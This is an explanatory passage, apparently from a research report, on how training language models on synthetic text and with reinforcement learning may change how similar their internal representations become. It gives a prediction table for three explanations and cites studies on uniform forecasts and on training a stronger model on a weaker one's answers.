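Developers now train models on text generated by other models and use reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen behavior that succeeds at a task. Both practices change where the data come from, so the explanations predict different effects on how similar models' representations are.

| Change in training | If shared documents are the main cause | If shared selection is the main cause | If world structure is the main cause |
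|---|---|---|---|
| Developers generate text with the same model | Rises if they use the same generated text, otherwise falls | Stays high, because the text carries the same habits | Little change, unless the text loses information about the world |
| Each developer generates text with its own model | Falls | Falls slowly, as the models' habits drift apart | Little change, with the same exception |
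| Reinforcement learning with checkable results, such as working code | Falls, because each model learns from its own attempts | Falls where developers choose different kinds of task | Rises as models master more kinds of task |
| Reinforcement learning from people's ratings | Falls | Stays high if the raters have similar tastes | Rises only if the ratings reward accuracy |

Two other influences could obscure these effects. A model trained on another model's output may inherit that model's representations even if both explanations based on human data are wrong. Reinforcement learning on a few narrow tasks could make models differ whichever explanation is right, as naming only shapes or only digits did in the Duke experiments.

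Direct measurements of how either practice changes representations are hard to find, and the closest evidence concerns outputs. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's answers varied less than its training data, and least of all after reinforcement learning from human ratings. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes uniform forecasts to similar training, which teaches a model to produce the answers people prefer. In its simulated markets, ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one copy (70.2 per cent). But the copies share all their parameters, so their correlated errors do not show which stage of training was responsible.

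Models may also gain less from training on each other's answers when they are more similar. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models, trained the stronger model in each pair on the weaker one's answers, and found that the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more. If synthetic data makes models more alike, this kind of training should help less.
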